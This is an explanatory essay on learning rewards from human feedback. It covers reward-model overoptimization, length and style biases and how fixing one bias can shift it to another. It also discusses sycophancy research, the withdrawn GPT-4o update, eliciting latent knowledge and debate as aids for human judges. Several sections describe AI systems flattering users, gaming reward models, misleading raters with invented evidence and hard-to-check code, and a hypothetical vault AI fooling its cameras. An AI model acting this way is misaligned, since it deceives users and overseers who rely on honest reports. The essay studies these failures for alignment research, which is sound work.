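Chen and colleagues ran each method five times with different random seeds. In the task with a strip of lava to cross, ordinary preference learning earned an average return of 8.70 with a standard deviation of 12.83. The deviation is large because some runs learned the intended goal and others learned the wrong one. Training runs that differ only in their random seeds can therefore learn different concepts, as assumed in the earlier example of the grip and its appearance.

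The researchers' own method, IMPEC, did better. The rater judges whichever run would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, and IMPEC places that run in a complete ranking of all the runs so far. In the lava task it earned 17.65, with a standard deviation of only 1.97. These results come from its inventors, who call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". In a task of walking to the correct door, every method tested did badly. IMPEC can also choose only from existing runs, so it can separate two features only if they differ in some of those runs.

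### Watching agreement break down

The gap between a learned reward and the true one can widen while a policy trains. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labelled. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and tracked the gold model's score. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

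The gold model was itself a network trained on human choices, so its score can't establish whether answers were good. The experiment does show that a close imitation of *any* fixed standard may stop being close once something optimises against the imitation. The gold score rises at first, but we can't tell from the smaller model's own score when that rise ends.

Final answers in mathematics give a firmer standard. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to train reward models for maths problems. An ordinary reward model picked the better of two new solutions 67.9% of the time, and one trained by an earlier method called InfoRM did so 66.1% of the time. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model then answered 67.8% of problems correctly, while the policy trained on InfoRM's answered 48.0%, down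 from 66.9% before this training. As training went on, the InfoRM policy's predicted reward diverged sharply from its accuracy. Yang and colleagues were testing InfoRM as a competitor to their own method, and its inventors might have got better results from it, but the comparison accuracies still gave almost no indication that the policy would get so much worse.

### Length, style and agreement in language

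For language, most of the attention has gone to three correlated features of an answer, which are its length, its style (headings, bullet points, a confident tone) and its agreement with what the user thinks. These are harder to isolate than the colour of a key. A longer answer may be better because it explains more, but raters may also like length for its own sake, and ordinary comparisons don't separate the two effects. To separate them, researchers edit the surface of an answer and keep its content.

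RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests whether reward models favor correct answers regardless of style. It pairs a correct answer with one that contains a subtle error, and provides each in concise, detailed, and detailed and formatted versions. In the hardest comparisons, the correct answer has the plainer style. Leading reward models of the time averaged 46.6% accuracy on these, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. They had usually scored well on benchmarks that didn't set style against content.

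Lu, Yang and colleagues (April 2026) tested how reward models handle length and relevance in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They had a language model lengthen good answers without changing their content, and then shorten the results again. A reward model that ignored length would choose each version about half the time. An ordinary one, built on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, favoured one length over the other in about three quarters of the pairs. In another test, the long answer drifted slightly off topic while remaining polite and fluent. The ordinary reward model scored the on-topic answer higher in 50.0% of pairs, no better than chance.

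Longer answers don't always get higher scores. In the maths experiments of Yang and colleagues, ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions. A correction that assumes raters and reward models score longer answers higher could therefore make things worse in some subjects.

These features are also connected. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. Presumably it takes fewer words to agree with someone than to explain tactfully that they behaved badly. A developer who penalises long answers may therefore encourage flattery.

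Adding a second judge doesn't necessarily expose such habits. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human raters agreed only 73% of the time. The language models he tested matched the human labels in 70% to 74% of cases. He takes the high agreement between the two models to indicate that they rely on similar features of the text. If so, the second model's verdict adds much less evidence than an independent opinion would.

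### Attempts to remove the dependence

Yang and colleagues propose CausalRM, a reward model that splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the score only from the part they call causal. They train a second network to predict the raters' choices from the other part, and adjust the split until that network can't. They hope this will leave what the raters cared about in the causal part and move length and stock phrases to the other.

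In one experiment, researchers added the same cheerful opening line to 80% of the better answers in the training data and 20% of the worse ones. The line then appeared only in the better answer in 64% of pairs, only in the worse one in 4%, and in both or neither in 32%. A reward model that relied only on this line, and guessed when both answers or neither had it, would have been right 64 + 16 = 80% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on the unaltered data got only 70.6% of new comparisons right, so the added line predicted the labels better than that model did.

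In the test data the line appeared in 30% of both kinds of answer, so it did not help to tell them apart. The ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%. CausalRM's scores for maths solutions also varied very little with length. On the unaltered data it was slightly more accurate than the best alternative, with 72.3% against 71.1% in dialogue and 70.1% against 68.3% in maths.

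The method's inventors report good results, but it isn't obvious why the method should work. Comparisons show only which features predict raters' choices, and the planted opening line predicted them very well. Forcing everything predictive out of the "non-causal" part would seem to push the line into the part that determines the score. CausalRM also limits how much information the scoring part can hold, which may be what kept the line out. But such a limit favours simple features, and in the feeding task the simple feature was the wrong one. The test also covers less than its name, "sycophantic bias", suggests, because the opening line is a fixed string of words, while agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion takes a different form in every conversation.

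Lu and colleagues decided in advance that the reward model should score answers on whether they address the question. Their method, CARP, tries to reconstruct a numerical summary of the question from the answer alone. A large error suggests that the answer has little to do with the question. To make the reconstruction ignore style, they trained it on four answers to each question from different sources, so that the question was the main thing the answers had in common. They used the error to adjust the reward model's training, which in effect raises the scores of on-topic answers.

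In Lu and colleagues' own tests, this largely removed the preference for one length, since the choices between longer and shorter versions came out at 48% to 52%. The share of pairs in which the on-topic answer scored higher rose from 50.0% to 64.2%. The 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark, rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, and a smaller model lost about four points on those questions. Lu and colleagues explain that a refusal to help with something harmful looks off topic. They also warn that a false answer can be on topic.

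In one check by Lu and colleagues, the reconstruction error distinguished good answers from padded or flattering rewrites of them 87.7% of the time. It distinguished the answers that raters had chosen from those they had rejected only 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. The error is evidently a separate measure of one aspect of quality that Lu and colleagues had reason to think important, not a measure of what the raters wanted. They had to decide for themselves that this aspect mattered, because the comparisons didn't contain that judgement. SteerRM, which suppresses style features inside a reward model, similarly relies on someone to say which features are unwanted.

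### When one correction causes another fault

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting a reward model for one feature can shift its influence to another, and that the usual tests can't detect this. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the score

new score = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

where a token is a word or a piece of one. With λ at 0 there is no penalty for length, and with λ at 8 every extra 100 tokens cost 8 points. They trained the model four times at each of three settings.

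The penalty reduced average length from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's accuracy on trivia questions answered in its own words fell from 56% to 41%, while the average confidence it expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less informative, since the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. The same training without the penalty left all of these measures roughly unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

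The likely reason is that hedging takes words. "I'm not certain, but it may have been 1912" is longer than "1912", and reward models tend to score confident answers highly anyway. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have declared the correction a success. Although flattery was linked to short answers, the model did not become measurably more likely to give way to users. The experiment shows that the shift can happen without anyone planting the connection between length and confidence, but it used only one small model trained on one reward model, so it doesn't show how common the shift is.

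They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out such a shift. The same corrected reward model can have quite different effects depending on which policy somebody trains with it. In the usual form of RLHF, a penalty keeps the trained policy close to the one it started from, and the best policy is then

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of that penalty. Suppose that β is 1 and that, on some question, a confident bluff scores 2 and an honest hedge scores 1. Training multiplies the odds of bluffing by exp(1), or about 2.7. A policy that bluffed 1% of the time will now do so 2.7% of the time, which might go unnoticed. One that bluffed 30% of the time will do so 54% of the time. The reward model's scores are identical in both cases, so every statistic computed from a fixed set of scored answers is identical as well.

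The theorem extends this to corrections. With everything about the test held fixed, including the true reward of each tested answer, four different starting policies lead to four different outcomes: the correction works, it helps overall while another unwanted feature grows, it does harm by shifting the bias, or it does harm by overcorrecting. CausalRM's results on length and the planted line came from fixed sets of answers, so they aren't enough on their own to distinguish these outcomes. Its results on the accuracy of maths policies are better evidence because they measure what the trained policy did.

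Lamparth and colleagues tested a published length correction on five reward models. When answers to all questions were pooled, the correction reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. This pooled average obscured a dependence on length among answers to the same question, which are the answers a policy has to choose between. Within questions, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four depended on length more strongly than before the correction, but in the opposite direction.

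Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference learning. Five made the true reward worse in at least one setting, though in two of these cases the harm appeared only when they repeated the tests. Twelve others reported that the trained policy had improved, but didn't report enough about other unwanted features to show that none had grown. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on a trained policy's true reward. So none of the 30 established that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere, though some may have done so.

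Their remedy is to train policies with and without the correction, then compare them on the true reward and on a list of other features, including at least length, confidence and flattery. They prove that this is enough to tell the four outcomes apart, but the proof covers only the listed features and requires the true reward of the trained policies' answers. Somebody can look that up for trivia and arithmetic, but for most of what people ask a chatbot, the nearest available substitute is a rater's opinion.

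## What raters and users reward

A rater may prefer one chatbot answer to another because it is more accurate, more polite or quicker to read, and her choice doesn't show which. Her choice also depends on what her instructions tell her to prioritize. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The same contractor could therefore prefer one answer during labelling and the other during evaluation, even if her opinion of each answer stayed the same.

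The contractors hadn't written the prompts, so they also had to guess what the user wanted. At first they marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. A narrow question makes it clearer which concept the rater applied, but somebody has to know in advance that it is worth asking.

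### What agreement between raters establishes

Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as researchers did in an earlier project on summaries. They also hired a second group without the screening test, which was meant to find people who were good at spotting harmful answers and sensitive to the preferences of different groups. This unscreened group agreed slightly more often, 77% of the time, so a higher agreement rate does not prove better judgement.

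Suppose every comparison has a right answer and two raters make their mistakes independently. If each is right 84% of the time, they agree in 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of cases, counting those where both are right and those where both are wrong. An agreement rate of 73% could therefore come from fairly good raters, or from two raters who each pick the more *confident* answer 84% of the time. If confidence were unrelated to truth, the second pair would be right only half the time.

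Disagreement is more informative than agreement. When two raters disagree about a comparison that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong, so a disagreement rate of 27% means that their average error rate is at least 13.5%. Agreement doesn't limit how often they are wrong, because they may both make the same mistake. This is plausible because raters on the same project usually share an interface, instructions and a time limit, and the people who watched the grasping robot all saw it through the same camera.

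### The argument from predictable mistakes

Measuring agreement between raters doesn't reveal the mistakes they share, and a model can also learn those mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in item 20 of the institute's *AGI Ruin* that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their ratings therefore includes the errors, and a learner that gets better at predicting the ratings will learn the errors too.

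Suppose raters mark 100 statements as true or false and get 10 wrong, all of them popular misconceptions. The concept *true* matches 90 of the labels, but *what raters believe* matches all 100. More feedback of the same kind widens the gap, so 1,000 statements would give 900 matches against 1,000. *What raters believe* fits the evidence better than the intended concept does, whereas quus and grue fitted it only as well as the ordinary concepts did.

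Mistaken labels would soon outweigh a learner's preference for simple concepts. Suppose the learner starts by favouring *true* by a million to one, and expects either concept to match 90% of labels. Each label that only the rival matches multiplies the odds in the rival's favour by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Seven such labels multiply them by about 4.8 million, so the learner would then favour the rival. If one label in ten is mistaken, this would take about 70 statements. Networks don't explicitly weigh hypotheses in this way, but the calculation gives an idea of how strongly a network would need to favour the intended concept at the start.

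*What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of Skade's introduction to alignment, applies the argument to honesty. It describes a hypothetical chatbot in which one component learns to predict reward from the chatbot's internal thoughts. That component could learn to favour text that matches the chatbot's own beliefs, which would be a kind of honesty. But a chatbot that predicts users' replies also needs to represent users' beliefs, and comparing the text with those is about as simple. Comparing it with users' beliefs predicts reward better, because it also works when a user rewards a falsehood he hasn't noticed or marks down a truth he doesn't accept. Skade says that current language models aren't built like this. They start from human writing, which is probably a big part of why they are mostly nice.

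One reply is that mistakes may be irregular. If the ten wrong labels came from tiredness and misclicks, no rule would pick them out. A network could memorise them, but this wouldn't help with new statements, and *true* would remain the best predictor. Even predictable mistakes have to be quite frequent before the rival concept predicts the labels better. If raters fall for a kind of misconception 40% of the time, a learner that calls those statements false will still match more labels than one that calls them true.

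Frequent mistakes by raters would still weaken the preference for truth. In the logistic formula, a correct answer that raters choose 90% of the time scores 2.2 points higher than the wrong answer, while one that they choose 60% of the time scores only 0.4 points higher. A wrong answer could make up that smaller gap with a confident tone or extra length.

A second reply is that the rival may be harder to learn. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, Tyre suggests that a system won't have a detailed model of its raters early in training. Simpler lessons, such as not hurting people, might be learned first and persist. Wentworth answers that training rewards high ratings, so whenever ratings differ from what people want, training favours the system that pursues the ratings. Tyre also notes that his hope depends on the system generalising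 far enough to see that stabbing and shooting people are bad for the same reason, but not so far that it concludes "bad" means whatever raters mark down. Neither offers measurements, and it would take experiments to find the order in which networks learn these things.

Correcting wrong labels is worth doing to reduce errors, but it may not make the intended concept the best fit. Suppose ten of 100 labels are wrong because the raters were mistaken, and a careful second check corrects six of them. *True* now matches 96 labels and *what raters believe* matches 94. But *what passes the second check* matches all 100, even though it differs from the truth in four cases.

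Raters who never made a mistake would remove this problem, since *true* and *what raters believe* would match every label equally well. But as Wentworth points out, the labels would then again underdetermine which concept the system learns. A system trained on ratings of people's happiness might pursue their happiness or just ratings that indicate it.

Yudkowsky goes much further and concludes that a system which perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people who gave them. That conclusion depends on assumptions about how powerful the system is and whether it pursues ratings at all. The claim about which concept best fits the labels instead assumes that raters make predictable mistakes, and people can check whether they do.

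### How much people reward agreement

People like to be agreed with, and this is the most studied candidate for such a mistake. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found this behaviour in all five assistants tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the older Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it.

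To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and then fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from these features. The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

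Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters were evidently rewarding a mixture of features, and agreement still counted after controlling for the other 22.

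In another experiment, crd-workers chose between two replies to a user who had stated a misconception. One reply corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed. To make the agreeing reply persuasive, the researchers sampled 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five workers judged each pair of replies, across 266 misconceptions, without being able to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Because they were judging replies to somebody else's mistake, the result is better evidence that people believe persuasive falsehoods than that they enjoy flattery. It may understate how often users prefer agreement when they rate replies to their own messages.

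The reward model used to train Claude 2 also preferred the explained correction in most cases, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred the persuasive agreement 45% of the time. It preferred the agreement to an unexplained correction 95% of the time. Some of that is presumably a preference for explanation over flat contradiction, which is reasonable in itself. But a policy trained on these scores would learn that detailed agreement with a misconception gets more reward than a brief correction.

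The same reward model favoured flattery less when the conversation began with a request for truthful answers. It could therefore separate truth from agreement better than its ordinary scores suggested, but the feedback hadn't trained it to do so by default.

Human feedback can't be the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When they instead used the reward model to pick the best of several answers, some forms decreased.

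Agreement is also often the right response, as when a user says that Paris is the capital of France. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated cases by whether the user's claim was valid. They used a language model to label the claims and to rate each answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In one check, the model's labels for whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority label of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples.

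They applied this to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used, crowd-workers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between answers from two models. In Community Alignment, a dataset for studying differences in values, people in five countries chose among four answers. The last column of the table covers only invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. It gives the share of cases in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

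| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. This preference is weak, and in many cases the user's claim was valid and deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that models flatter because raters generally prefer flattery.

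The 23-point difference in Chatbot Arena is harder to dismiss. These voters were judging replies to their own messages, and they favoured agreement much more when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. The two answers usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better in other ways. But the Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly the other way on the same kind of claim. The mistake that Yudkowsky's argument relies on is apparently common among some raters and absent among others, depending on who they are, what examples they see and what question they answer.

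Even a dataset without mistakes could teach a model to flatter. If most users' claims are valid, agreeing with the user is usually correct, so agreement correlates with good answers. CoinRun agents learned to run to the right in much the same way, from rewards that were always correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how many valid and invalid claims a dataset contains and rebalancing it before training.

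Strong optimisation can also make a weakly preferred behaviour much more common. In the logistic formula, winning 59% of the time corresponds to a lead of about 0.36 points. If a reward model gave that lead to agreement itself, and the penalty for straying from the starting policy had strength β = 0.1, then by the formula from the previous section, optimisation would multiply the odds of an agreeable answer by exp(3.6), or about 37. A policy that had given agreeable answers 5% of the time would then give them about 66% of the time.

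Models can learn flattery without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour agreement. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised them. In a test of 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by about 7 points without further training. They also cite Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

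### Whether training on approval misleads raters

The studies of preference data look at choices people have already made. A model trained on approval might also make its raters worse at judging. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers whose correctness the researchers knew.

In the question task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right. They also saw which answer a model had chosen and its argument for that answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so few people could have read a whole one in three minutes. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.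 They judged outputs from a model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which.

For questions, Wen and colleagues trained with two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of answers in this task and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it had a large effect on the people judging their outputs. The last column gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

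| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False approval, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Guessing at random between two possible answers gives an error rate of 50%, so after the training in the first row, people did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for both models' answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

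The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as plausible economic statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. They wrote three to five tests, and a wrong program could pass them all. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was easier to reject because it failed the first test a student tried.

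Wen and colleagues chose the programming reward after noticing that people wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. People's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with whether a program passed the two simplest tests, 0.49 with whether it was actually correct, and 0.63 with another person's verdicts. Passing a couple of easy tests therefore predicted the ratings better than correctness did, and nearly as well as a second rater. These correlations are a measured example of Yudkowsky's argument, although the gap would be wider than usual if they included programs from the model that had been trained to pass easy tests.

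The comparison between the models before and after training is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, which may explain much of the result. They corrected the problems in one experiment, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claims. According to the full critique, the reward model in the first row of the table received the question and two possible answers, but apparently not the passage the question was about. Without the passage, a reward model can't check a quotation or a statistic, so it can judge an answer by little except how convincing the argument sounds.

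The critics don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object to this evidence that standard training leads models to do so in practice. Their objection applies less to the error rates before reinforcement learning, which were already high. Under time pressure, people accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers from a model not yet optimised for their approval. The rates after training are still evidence that people *can* be misled to that extent, but not that an ordinary training run would do it.

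### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to the company's two published accounts, user feedback and trial results had looked good before the release. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update.

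A trial can only estimate how often people like a model's answers, however many users it has. The testers had far less data, but their doubts turned out to be the better guide, presumably because they asked whether the model was behaving well and not just whether they liked a reply. Flattery may also be hard to notice in a single answer, because praise for one business plan is pleasant and might be deserved. It starts to look suspicious only when the model praises every plan.

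The update failed in public, and people quickly noticed. Users who had approved of individual answers, or other users like them, could object to the overall pattern, much as the larger community can overrule the raters at one camera. They could do this because the flattery was blatant. A milder version might have pleased users just as much in the trial without provoking complaints.

The cause of the flattery is less clear. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is an obvious possible cause. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and its early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' result with user profiles makes it plausible that memory contributed. To find out how much the ratings contributed,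 someone would have to retrain the model without that reward and change nothing else.

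## Whether assisted judges can tell the concepts apart

A better view may be enough to correct raters who keep approving the wrong thing, as when OpenAI added white lines to help raters judge depth in the robot grasping task. But the researchers added the lines because they had already noticed how the robot was fooling the raters and knew that depth would expose it. They would not have known what to draw if they hadn't noticed the problem.

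Raters need another source of help with tricks they don't notice. The obvious one is the model, which may contain information about the scene that they can't see.

### Asking the model what it knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. Its main part, a network called the predictor, takes the vault camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best. Many of the possible action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

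But the predictor must have taken the tampering into account to work out what the camera would show afterwards, so in that sense it seems to know that the diamond is gone. The problem of getting a model to report such knowledge is called *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Installing more cameras might work in practice, but Christiano and his co-authors don't want to rely on that, because a capable enough system could plan around all of them and the owner would be in an arms race with her own security system.

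A first approach is to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak system runs the vault and they are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would get all of these cases right. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's internal representation of the diamond's location and translates it into words. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the predicted video would conclude, and outputs that conclusion.

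In every training case the person's conclusion was correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same rewards. Their answers differ only when the video shows a diamond that isn't there, which is when the owner most needs to ask. If the people make predictable mistakes in training, the human simulator fits their answers better, as in Yudkowsky's argument.

One proposed remedy is to have a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the others. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator knows what she did, so she can supply the right answer. Scoring against her answer penalizes a reporter that imitates the observer but not the direct translator.

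This remedy does not work against a third reporter, which predicts what a person would conclude after checking *all* hundred weaknesses. This reporter catches every trick that an operator could come up with. It fails only if the system exploits something that no person understands, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory, and no operator could have put such a case into the training data.

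Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people draw conclusions, while the direct translator only has to locate a few facts in the predictor. This may not work for a complex predictor, since the direct translator gets more complicated as the predictor does, and the size of the human simulator depends only on people. If the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, the rule that turns its atoms into "the diamond is on the pedestal" could become longer than a description of a person. Christiano and his co-authors concede that the example with atoms isn't very realistic, but they think translation may already be complex for existing networks, whose inner workings are hard to follow.

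Under this research method, a remedy counts as defeated once somebody describes a possible case in which it fails, however unlikely, so these counterexamples don't show that a real network would become a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that training on easy questions would produce honest answers to hard ones, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

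*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into theorems about an *evaluation simulator*, a system that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every optimal system is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not distinguish between optimal systems may produce an evaluation simulator.

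The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Real training methods favour some networks over others that fit the data equally well, and the theorem doesn't establish which ones, so honest reporters might still be the usual result. It does show that perfect feedback in training doesn't guarantee honesty if nothing else about the method favours it. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which excludes predictors with nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

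### Critics and debates

A rater can also get help from a second model that looks for faults in the first model's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics sometimes invented problems, so the rater has to decide when to trust them. A third model could help by criticising the critique.

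In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and reply to each other, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a wrong answer when an opponent points it out, rather than find it alone.

With the grasping robot, one model might argue that the hand holds the object, and its opponent might reply that the hand's shadow falls well in front of the object. That would help the judge see depth, as the white lines did, without any researcher having spotted the trick. But it works only if the picture shows a shadow or the judge can ask for a second view. If the judge can't check anything that distinguishes a real grasp from an apparent one, the debaters can only contradict each other.

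In early debate experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Researchers usually compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews these experiments, including those by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024). It reports that judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves. Elasky and colleagues take this to suggest that some of the advantage came from debaters quoting evidence, not from judges assessing answers better.

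In a newer study without a hidden passage, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. Each judge picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The five experiments included 507 people, each of whom saw only one discussion. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic.

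| What people did | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate and answered the same question again | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Questioned a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate and answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate and combined their verdicts by weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The p-value is the chance of a change at least this large if the discussion had no real effect. Debate clearly did more than consultancy to move people toward the correct answer. But guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the people in the first row went from worse than guessing to modestly better. Weighted voting brought a larger gain, though about a third of its verdicts were still wrong.

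Results were mixed when weaker models were the judges. When Carro and colleagues didn't give the models a starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance could more easily explain the drop. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single consultant on claims about COVID and climate, using GPT-4o and a small Qwen model as judges. The judges' accuracy varied more with the consultant, which helped them more than debate did when it was right and hurt them more when it was wrong.

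Elasky and colleagues may have found why the results vary so much. In their version, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. No model has to defend an answer it would otherwise reject. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points, compared with letting the proposer argue alone, for three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference for the other two.

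In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, the critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could then work through that input. In these pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges did not reject many more correct ones. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to cite the critic's opinion as evidence instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge, but the pattern makes sense, because a second opinion is useful if it comes from someone who knows more and gives you something to check.

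A single critique gave most of the benefit and the later rounds of argument added almost nothing, at least when the models weren't training on the judges' verdicts.

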